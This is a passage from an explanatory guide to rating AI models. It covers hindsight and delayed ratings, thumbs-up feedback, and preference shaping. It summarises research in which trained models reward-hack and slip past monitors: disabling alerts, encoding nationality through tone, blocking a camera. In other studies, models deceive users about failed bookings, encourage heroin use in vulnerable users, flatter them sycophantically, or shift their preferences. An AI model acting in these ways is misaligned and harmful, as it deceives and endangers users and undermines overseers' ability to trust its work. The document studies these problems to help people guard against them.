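The difference of 0.05 in the first ratings could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.14, but the difference of 1.06 in the second ratings is more than five times its standard error. Ratings of the model trained on hindsight hardly changed when people learned the outcome, so its users had formed fairly accurate expectations during the conversation. Their first ratings also correlated with their true utility.

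Even with 200 participants, these results have limited generality. Participants saw only prepared replies, so they could not press the assistant on a vague answer. The figures for each model come from its replies in only ten scenarios. The outcome was also a single fact that anyone could check.

People who left without buying learned nothing new, so they couldn't discover that they had missed a suitable television. If training used the same rule, an assistant could protect its ratings by talking customers out of good purchases. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to see both the result of the user's choice and what the alternatives would have led to.

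### When the simulated person is wrong

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations. The majority agreed with the simulated customer's preference on all ten, and the simulated customer's decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. Ten pairs are too few to be conclusive, because a simulator that was right only 80% of the time would still match the majority on all ten about one time in nine. Predicting whether a shopper wants the required feature is also one of the easiest predictions of this kind.

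Teaching is harder to simulate. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes tests in which language models played students with a particular misconception. The simulated students responded almost identically whether the feedback addressed their misconception or a different one. They tended to drop the mistaken belief and solve the problem again. Hindsight ratings based on such students would be nearly useless, because a bad explanation would appear to work as well as a good one.

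The evaluator may be wrong too. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared language models' ratings of feedback with those of real learners and found limited reliability for both groups and individuals. The models overrated feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols. A tutor trained on their ratings would probably learn to write such feedback, even if every simulated outcome were correct.

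### When the effects take months or years

Liang and colleagues prove that a hindsight rating approaches the rating of someone who knows every consequence as the period it covers gets longer. The remaining error comes from everything that hasn't happened yet, and its upper limit is proportional to

γ^(N+1)

where N is the number of time steps the evaluator sees and γ is the importance of each step relative to the one before. Suppose a step is a day and the evaluator sees 30 days. If each day matters 10% less than the previous one, only about 4% of the total weight still lies ahead. If each day matters 1% less, 73% does, and it would take about 230 days to bring that down to 10%. A month may be plenty for a restaurant recommendation but tells an evaluator little about a change of career.

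The longer a developer waits to ask for a rating, the fewer users reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37%, completed the second survey. The study corrected statistically for the dropouts, but a developer who simply averages the replies could be badly misled. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users end up satisfied, and that 45% of the satisfied users reply but only 25% of the others do. The developer gets 370 replies, 73% of them favourable, although only 60% of all users are satisfied.

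It is also hard to tell how much the advice contributed to what happened later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. The advice had temporarily lowered their well-being, but the researchers found no difference from the control group at the follow-up. If a trial this large finds no lasting effect on average, one user's well-being three weeks later is a very poor guide to whether a particular answer was good.

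Asking for the rating after a short delay can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments in which a relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than a relationship-avoiding one. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions and did not lead to better psychological or social health. An evaluator who asked after the first few sessions would have preferred the relationship-seeking version.

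### Asking real users again two days later

For everyday tasks, a delay of a day or two may be enough to change people's minds. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* with a browser extension that eight people used for two weeks. The extension asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as shopping, travel and homework. If they later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, it showed them the old conversation and asked for a new rating.

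The extension recorded 182 conversations and got both ratings for 71, on average 44 hours apart. Users lowered their trust rating 32 times and raised it 8 times. They lowered their accuracy rating 20 times and raised it 3 times. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after consulting several papers.

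Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount: it fell (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. Eight people, who used the chatbots mostly for homework, are also too few to show how often later ratings differ in general, and a related email doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice. The study is more useful for showing why people revise their ratings: they try the advice, check it elsewhere, or look back at what they had asked. Someone who has done none of these has little new information, however long the developer waits.

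### The case against rewarding outcomes

Waiting for outcomes before rating a model gives it an incentive to influence those outcomes, and not always by doing better work. Suppose a developer waits a month to rate the assistant that sped up the payments program, then bases the rating on the number of duplicate payments reported. The assistant could get a good rating by restoring the check it removed, or by switching off the alert that reports duplicates.

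Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the second option multi-step reward hacking, because switching off the alert only pays off when combined with the faulty program. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the reward for such plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning over several steps, training chooses the action at step i to maximise the rewards that follow:

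r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

r(i) + a(i)

Here the overseer sets a(i) by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing the results. Switching off the alert would therefore earn a reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising. So MONA doesn't prevent the false claim that a television has 8K, because that deception takes a single step and influences the kind of forecast on which MONA bases rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and would leave single-step deception to other methods, such as better tools for the overseer.

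#### Three experiments

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards at each step. Only ordinary training let later rewards influence earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple, correct tests that a poor program could pass, so it earned high rewards but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to lower rewards but better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so the size of the effect is hard to generalize.

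In the second, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers created the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never noticed. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

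In the third, an agent on a simple grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results for a neural network version from the original team's published data. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA.

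#### How the overseer forms an opinion

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment. They had a frozen model, which no longer learned, make a decision from each rewritten application, and used the outcome of that decision as the approval. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

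They cite this as a warning about the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, which also rates an answer by what someone does with it in a simulation. But the outcome score in the loan experiment was wrong, since it rewarded decisions based on nationality. In the shop, the outcome score measured what the customer wanted, and the model's wording couldn't change whether a television had an 8K screen. The two results are therefore compatible. Hindsight helps when the outcome shown to the evaluator is the one that matters and the model can't fake it, and it can do harm when either condition fails.

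Under MONA, an overseer who approves only of plans that make sense in advance will reject good ideas that nobody understands yet. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake until it helped win the game. They expected MONA to reduce performance and, in 2025, advised against using it on the systems available then.

The overseer also has to be good at forecasting. In the grid experiment, approval came from a calculation that had the intended behaviour built in. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to predict which actions would lead to the intended behaviour and which to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets anything done has few chances to cheat. Training also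 lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so a longer run might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

### Matching the timing to the task

The choice depends on how soon the outcome becomes clear, whether the evaluator can check it, and whether the model can interfere with it.

| Task | When to ask for the rating that goes into training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
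| Advice on buying a product with a stated feature | After the user learns what they bought | The outcome is quick to check and the assistant can't change it |
| A factual answer the user will rely on | After the user has checked it elsewhere | The answer itself may be the user's only evidence at first |
| Work by an agent that can edit tests, logs or alerts | Before each step | The agent could tamper with the evidence of later results |
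| Deleting records or sending money | Before the step | A bad rating afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm |
| Advice on a career or relationship | Soon after the answer, with the material facts | Later events depend on much besides the advice |

The last row is a compromise, because even a well-informed user has to predict how their career will go. If the rating were requested later, luck would affect it and some users wouldn't reply. A later rating might also be higher because the person's values had changed.

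A developer can get some of the benefit of both methods by training on approval of single steps and using later outcomes only for measurement. The objection to rewarding outcomes doesn't apply if they never affect the reward. For the payments program, the developer could approve or reject each change before it runs, then compare a random sample of payments with bank records a month later. If duplicate payments turn up after approved changes, the overseer needs better information about that kind of change.

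## Interpret ratings from ordinary users

Most of the ratings described so far came from people recruited, instructed and paid by a researcher or developer. A user who clicks the thumbs-up button has received no instructions and is often judging an answer about their own life. Developers still want these ratings because they cost nothing to collect, arrive constantly and show what keeps customers happy.

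### How users differ from paid raters

Paid raters judge whatever the developer sends them, while users choose when to rate a conversation. Anthropic expects users to do so mostly when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad, so its data probably overrepresent both. Each user rating also covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up after forty messages doesn't show which message prompted it or whether the user would have preferred a different reply.

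Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at a flatmate probably hopes to hear yes, but a paid rater reading the same conversation gains nothing from either answer. Users may also have to trust the assistant's account of its own work, such as a claim that a restaurant booking went through.

The model also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. A rater is usually anonymous to the model, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, and any notes the assistant keeps from earlier conversations, show what this person likes to hear. Paid raters who chat with the model before rating it also reveal their preferences through their messages.

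### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model towards the best rated and away from the worst rated. This training method works with single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

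They set up four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking software fails out of sight | Good news | To report a successful booking, change the subject or talk the user out of it |
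| A user hesitates over a harmful act | The pleasant experience that follows if they go ahead | To leave out the risks |
| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with calls for violence |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him that a small dose of heroin was a great idea.

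The third row also shows a limit of hindsight ratings. One simulated user had received an organ transplant and was thinking of skipping a dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The model encouraged this, and the user skipped the dose and then reported feeling free. The later ratings covered only this first, most pleasant part of the outcome and would miss any organ failure months later.

#### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

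Real users probably wouldn't all reward an assistant for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on temptations with a mixed population, in which most simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice. The model saw notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave normally with the others.

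They illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises him for facing the problem and offers to explore its causes. When the notes describe him as gullible, it blames his staff and family and tells him that his wife should be more submissive.

A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose most users rate sound advice 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 1, while the vulnerable 2% rate sound advice 6 and harmful encouragement 10.

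| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.96 |
| Gives everyone harmful encouragement | 1.18 |
| Gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable 2% | 8.04 |

A model that can't tell users apart gets its highest average rating by giving everyone sound advice. If it can tell them apart, it can raise that average by another 0.08 points by harming vulnerable users, because nobody else's rating falls to offset the gain. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement, and an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

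The notes made this easy. In further tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model also learned to identify them by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in the first message, or by how they replied to its first answer, though it made more mistakes in some of these tests.

#### Safeguards that helped and backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it did improve the model's results on public benchmarks. On a test of sycophantic answers, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.14, and the model that encouraged users' temptations scored 0.06 once safety data had been mixed in. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have concluded that the harmful model was safer.

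They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones, to keep good ratings for bad advice out of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. When the software failed to book a film festival pass for one user, the model didn't mention the error, so the user might never find out about it. The model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

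In the conversations about temptation and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. So a developer can't assume that removing the worst examples will stop a model from learning the behaviour they show.

These results came from simulated users whose reactions the researchers had specified, so they don't show how many real people would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough to produce their results, and the 2% experiment supports this. It's less certain that a model could identify such people from the messier evidence in real conversations.

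### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

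In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used more recent data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

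Adding a reward can have this effect even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the candid answer if the thumbs reward has less than half the weight of the main reward, and the flattering answer if it has more. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used.

Before release, automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users. Some experts who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who liked the model, and decided that their approval outweighed the experts' doubts, a decision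 it later called wrong.

The trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just added the thumbs ratings to training, and a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whatever the quality of its answers.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the trial numbers are good, but it didn't promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

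It's unclear how much of the flattery came from the new reward, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and a model can also pick up sycophancy earlier in training. But the episode shows that a developer can have plenty of user approval, results from several kinds of test and the misgivings of a few experts, and still rely on the wrong evidence.

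### What users rated highly on Claude.ai

Anthropic had both the ratings and the conversations behind them. In the study that introduced the forest example, Sharma and colleagues first measured how often conversations have the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, used one version of Claude to remove clearly irrelevant ones, and used another to grade this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

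Severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in one in 50 to 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

In severe cases involving beliefs, Claude told people who thought they were under surveillance that they were right, sometimes with the single word "CONFIRMED". In cases involving value judgements, it judged whether a user's partner was toxic. In cases involving actions, it wrote many messages to a user's romantic interest, which the user appeared to send unchanged. Users mostly asked for these responses and rarely objected to them.

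The researchers then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings among flagged conversations with the share among all rated conversations.

| What the conversation might distort | Thumbs-up when there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up when distortion appeared to have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
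| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Hindsight probably explains part of the low ratings in the last column, with people approving until they see the consequences. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But the researchers also used regret as one of the signs that distortion had occurred. People who write that they regret taking the advice will naturally give it fewer thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly result from how distortion was defined.

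The same goes for the high ratings in the row on beliefs. The signs that someone had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied people. Users who later realised they had been misled, but never told Claude, would not appear in that group. The finding still matters to developers because these users gave good ratings to conversations that seem to have left them with false beliefs.

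#### What the ratings cannot settle

The high ratings for risky conversations don't prove that users liked the risky part, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern held within every subject area, so topic doesn't explain it, but differences between users might. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of messages, and someone who stays that long may like the assistant more than someone who leaves after two.

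The grading adds some uncertainty. Claude's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The study also covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anything that builds up over weeks.

Potentially distorting conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations during 2025, which could also mislead a developer. Suppose users send 1,000 ratings a month, including 400 complaints about broken code and 50 ratings of conversations about relationships. If a better model halves the complaints about code, relationships go from 5% of the ratings to 6.25%, even though users discuss them no more than before. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of shift in which conversations get rated as one of several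 possible explanations for the increase, but they can't distinguish between them.

#### What the reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model passes on the users' preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a distorting answer, such as by asking the assistant to settle a moral question, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from progressively larger groups of these answers. If the reward model favoured distorting answers, they should have been picked more often as the groups grew.

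Optimising harder against the reward model hardly changed the share of distorting answers in either direction. The reward model was therefore better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it gave no protection against distorting answers.

Some of the answers that counted as distorting look fairly harmless. One user had a report due, hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asked the assistant to decide what to do. One answer told them to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The reward model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. Under the usual formula, this means that evaluators would prefer the first about 73% of the time, and it's hard to say that they would be wrong.

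Anthropic has since dealt with part of the problem without relying on users' ratings. It reports that Claude gave sycophantic answers in 9% of conversations where people wanted guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. It identified the situations where this happened most and wrote training examples for them. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships.

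### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Researchers can assign people to assistants at random to avoid the problem of different people choosing different conversations. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly and were more eager to use it again.

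*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those assigned to an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, mostly situations where they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. One version of the assistant agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three ran on the same model with different instructions.

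People found the agreeable version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70).

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was one of the study's exploratory measures. If the difference is real, it would be very hard to detect in ratings. A user can't notice that she is a little less happy with her sister than she would otherwise have been, let alone trace this to an assistant she likes, so asking her again in three weeks wouldn't help.

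In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the agreeable version didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This is hard to reconcile with the results in *Science* unless the choice of comparison matters. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the agreeable version with a neutral assistant, whereas they describe earlier work as using an ordinary or challenging one. Some of the harm in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from people not being challenged rather than from being agreed with.

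### What if users want agreement?

In another of their studies, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with about a third expected by chance.

A developer could take this as permission. Adults may decide whom to talk to, and people don't fault a friend for taking their side after a bad day. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself and that their ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. A developer who overrides what users want for their own good is also in the position of the doctor in *Montgomery*.

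The participants' reasons support this reply up to a point. People who chose the agreeable version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So they weren't obviously confusing comfort with good advice, and their approval is decent evidence that the conversation was comforting.

Suppose an assistant tells 95% of users that they behaved well in a quarrel, whether they did or not. Its agreement is then no evidence that any one of them was right about their situation, just as three passing tests give an evaluator no evidence about a program if every program can produce them. Most people would want to know this before relying on the assistant's opinion, so it is a material fact for the survival test.

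The 500 participants were better informed than someone who rates a single answer, because they had seen the alternatives. But nobody had told them that one version had instructions to agree. They had exchanged only a few messages with each version and hadn't experienced the consequences. Ibrahim and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether explanations or warnings would change their choice.

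Such a test would be easy to run. Another 500 people could have the same three conversations and then learn how each version works. They could also see what the agreeable version tells the other person in the quarrel when that person describes it, and read the three-week results in plain words, including those that favour the agreeable version. If about 55% still chose that version, it would be hard to dismiss their preference as ignorance, though weeks of agreement might still have changed what people look for in a conversation. If only 30% did, a developer would know that much of the original approval had depended on what people hadn't been told.

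Even a fully informed preference has limits. The 54.6% is barely a majority, given a margin of error of about 4 points, so making agreement the default would go against the choice of nearly half the participants. The other person in a quarrel also has no say in the ratings.

### Rules for using these ratings

1. Read the conversation before rewarding the rating. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but the simulated users of Williams and colleagues also tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted that a booking had failed. A reviewer with the action record can tell whether the user disliked the work or the news, and only the work should count against the model.

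2. Train on a thumbs-up only where users can see the result for themselves, such as whether a rewritten letter sounds the way they wanted. Leave out ratings of advice on health and relationships, of moral verdicts, and of anything the model did out of the user's sight.

3. Don't use the same ratings to train a model and to approve its release. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release when the users in the trial are delighted.

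4. Change the user and keep the request. An auditor can run the same conversation twice, once with notes that describe an independent person and once with notes that describe a gullible one, as with Mateo. The tone may reasonably differ. If the advice about drugs, medicine or violence differs, the model has probably learned whom it can exploit.

5. Make the audit large enough for rare harm. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, a random sample needs about 150 conversations if the problem affects 2% of them, and about 3,900 if it affects one in 1,300. It is cheaper to draw extra conversations from personal topics, including highly rated ones, and correct for this with weights.

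6. Don't turn one user's request into everyone's default. If a woman asks for encouragement before an interview, the assistant can give it to her, and her thumbs-up shows that it helped her mood. It doesn't show that the next user, who asks whether his business plan makes sense, wants to hear that it does.

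## Check whether the model has changed what people want

The woman who asked about a job in another city might discuss it with the assistant every evening for a month. By the end, she knows about the rents and the four hours on the train each weekend, and she still approves of the advice to go. But she began the month putting her father before her career, and now puts her career first. No further fact would change her mind, so her approval passes the survival test, even if the assistant changed her priorities.

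Preference shaping means changing what a person wants or values, rather than what they believe. A developer who suspects it has to find out whether the assistant caused the change, and then whether the change was bad. A user who came to put her career first, for example, may have been right to do so.

### Earlier and later selves

The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which form when a process people don't control shrinks their wants to fit what they can get. The fox's contentment is poor evidence that he is as well off without grapes. Elster objected much less to people deliberately teaching themselves to want what they have.

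An assistant can lead a user to stop wanting what it failed to provide, much as the fox convinced himself he didn't want the grapes he couldn't reach. When the model that Williams and colleagues trained couldn't book a festival pass, it steered the user away from the festival, and a user who no longer wants to go has no reason to complain about the failed booking.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as having a child, which can change what people value in ways they can't foresee. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes the puzzle raised by such big decisions, which is whether to go by the values people hold when they decide or those they will hold when they live with the result. Richard Pettigrew answers in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should give some weight to the values of their past, present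 and future selves.

That may be good advice for someone choosing for themselves. A developer has a further problem, because the assistant helps shape the later self whose ratings determine its reward.

### A reward function that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. Ordinary reward learning assumes one fixed function that gives the value of each action to the person. In their model, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. When the AI takes action a in state s, the probability of what comes next is

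T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so one action can change both the world and the person who will judge it.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob value these actions very differently.

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
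|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI shows him conspiracy theories three times. The next table shows how this history scores under his initial preferences, his preferences at the time of each step, and his final preferences.

| Step | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
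| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| 3 | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| Total | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Leaving Bob alone three times scores +30 by any of these measures, because he never changes. An AI that maximises the initial score therefore leaves him alone, and one that maximises either of the others turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Weighting the scores doesn't remove the difficulty, because a weighted average of the initial and final scores favours influencing Bob once the final score has more than 55% of the weight.

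Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed what they want. The same worry applies to hindsight ratings, because a user whose values have changed will rate by the new values.

Learning the facts might still change Bob's mind, since a conspiracy theorist has false beliefs as well as new tastes. Another example from Carroll and colleagues has less to do with belief. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the numbers can recommend both.

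### Eight objectives compared

A third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate the life. Carroll and colleagues worked out what an AI would do under eight objectives. The table gives the results for people who start out natural, ambitious and tired, in that order. The AI looks at least three steps ahead unless the row is marked otherwise.

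| Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at that moment | Influences | Leaves alone | Nudges |
| The person at the end | Influences | Influences until the last step | Nudges |
| The person at the start | Leaves alone | Influences | Leaves alone |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves alone | Influences | Leaves alone |
| The person at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
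| The person at that moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Leaves alone | Influences | Leaves alone |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| One version that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |

Derek's column shows why scoring by initial preferences isn't a safe default. An AI that serves the ambitious Derek makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however miserable he becomes. This scoring can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the AI will work to keep him one.

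The two objectives that leave all three people alone avoid these harms but never help Diana. The stricter-sounding one, which requires every version of the person to do at least as well as without the AI, still permits some influence. For example, a tutor could change a pupil's attitude to mathematics if both the bored pupil and the keen one would rather have the tutor than go without. When the versions disagree as sharply as Bob's do, the AI can meet this requirement only by doing nothing. Only the objective in the last row can treat Bob and Diana differently, and it requires someone to decide which version of each person the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must balance the risk of doing too little against the risk of making such judgements badly.

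Making the AI more short-sighted helps only sometimes. Under current preferences, influencing Bob loses 100 points at first and gains points only from the third step, so an AI that looks two steps ahead leaves him alone. But clickbait brings an immediate gain and loses the user's trust later, so a short horizon encourages it. Looking far ahead is also risky. For a simple class of cases in which the change is irreversible, Carroll and colleagues prove that a sufficiently far-sighted AI will always change the person if the changed person would give clearly higher ratings in the long run.

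### Measuring change against a baseline

People's preferences change anyway, so a developer needs an estimate of how they would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a method for systems that choose what to show people online. They train a model on past choices to infer users' preferences and predict how these develop. They then use it to simulate a new recommender before anyone meets it, and compare the result with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes under the random one "natural preference shifts". The distance between the two is

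D = Σ E[x · u(recommender) − x · u(natural)]

where x is the item the user chose at each step, u is a set of preferences, and x · u is the item's value under them. If someone chooses ten videos that they now value at 8 each but would naturally have valued at 3, the distance is 50.

One simulation compared three recommenders. The first was trained for immediate engagement, the second for engagement over time, and the third for engagement over time with a penalty that made it also serve users' initial and natural preferences.

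| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement over time, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender looks best if you measure only engagement, but its users would have found the same items worthless by their original standards. Adding the penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained against their learned model of users instead of the simulated users.

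All the users were simulated, and the researchers made certain preferences easier to satisfy so that manipulation would be rewarded. The results show that the method can detect this kind of problem, but not how common it is. The baseline is also debatable. Showing people random videos is roughly like having no recommender, but giving them random answers would be a useless way to approximate having no chatbot. The penalty can discourage improvements as well as harm, because natural changes aren't always good.

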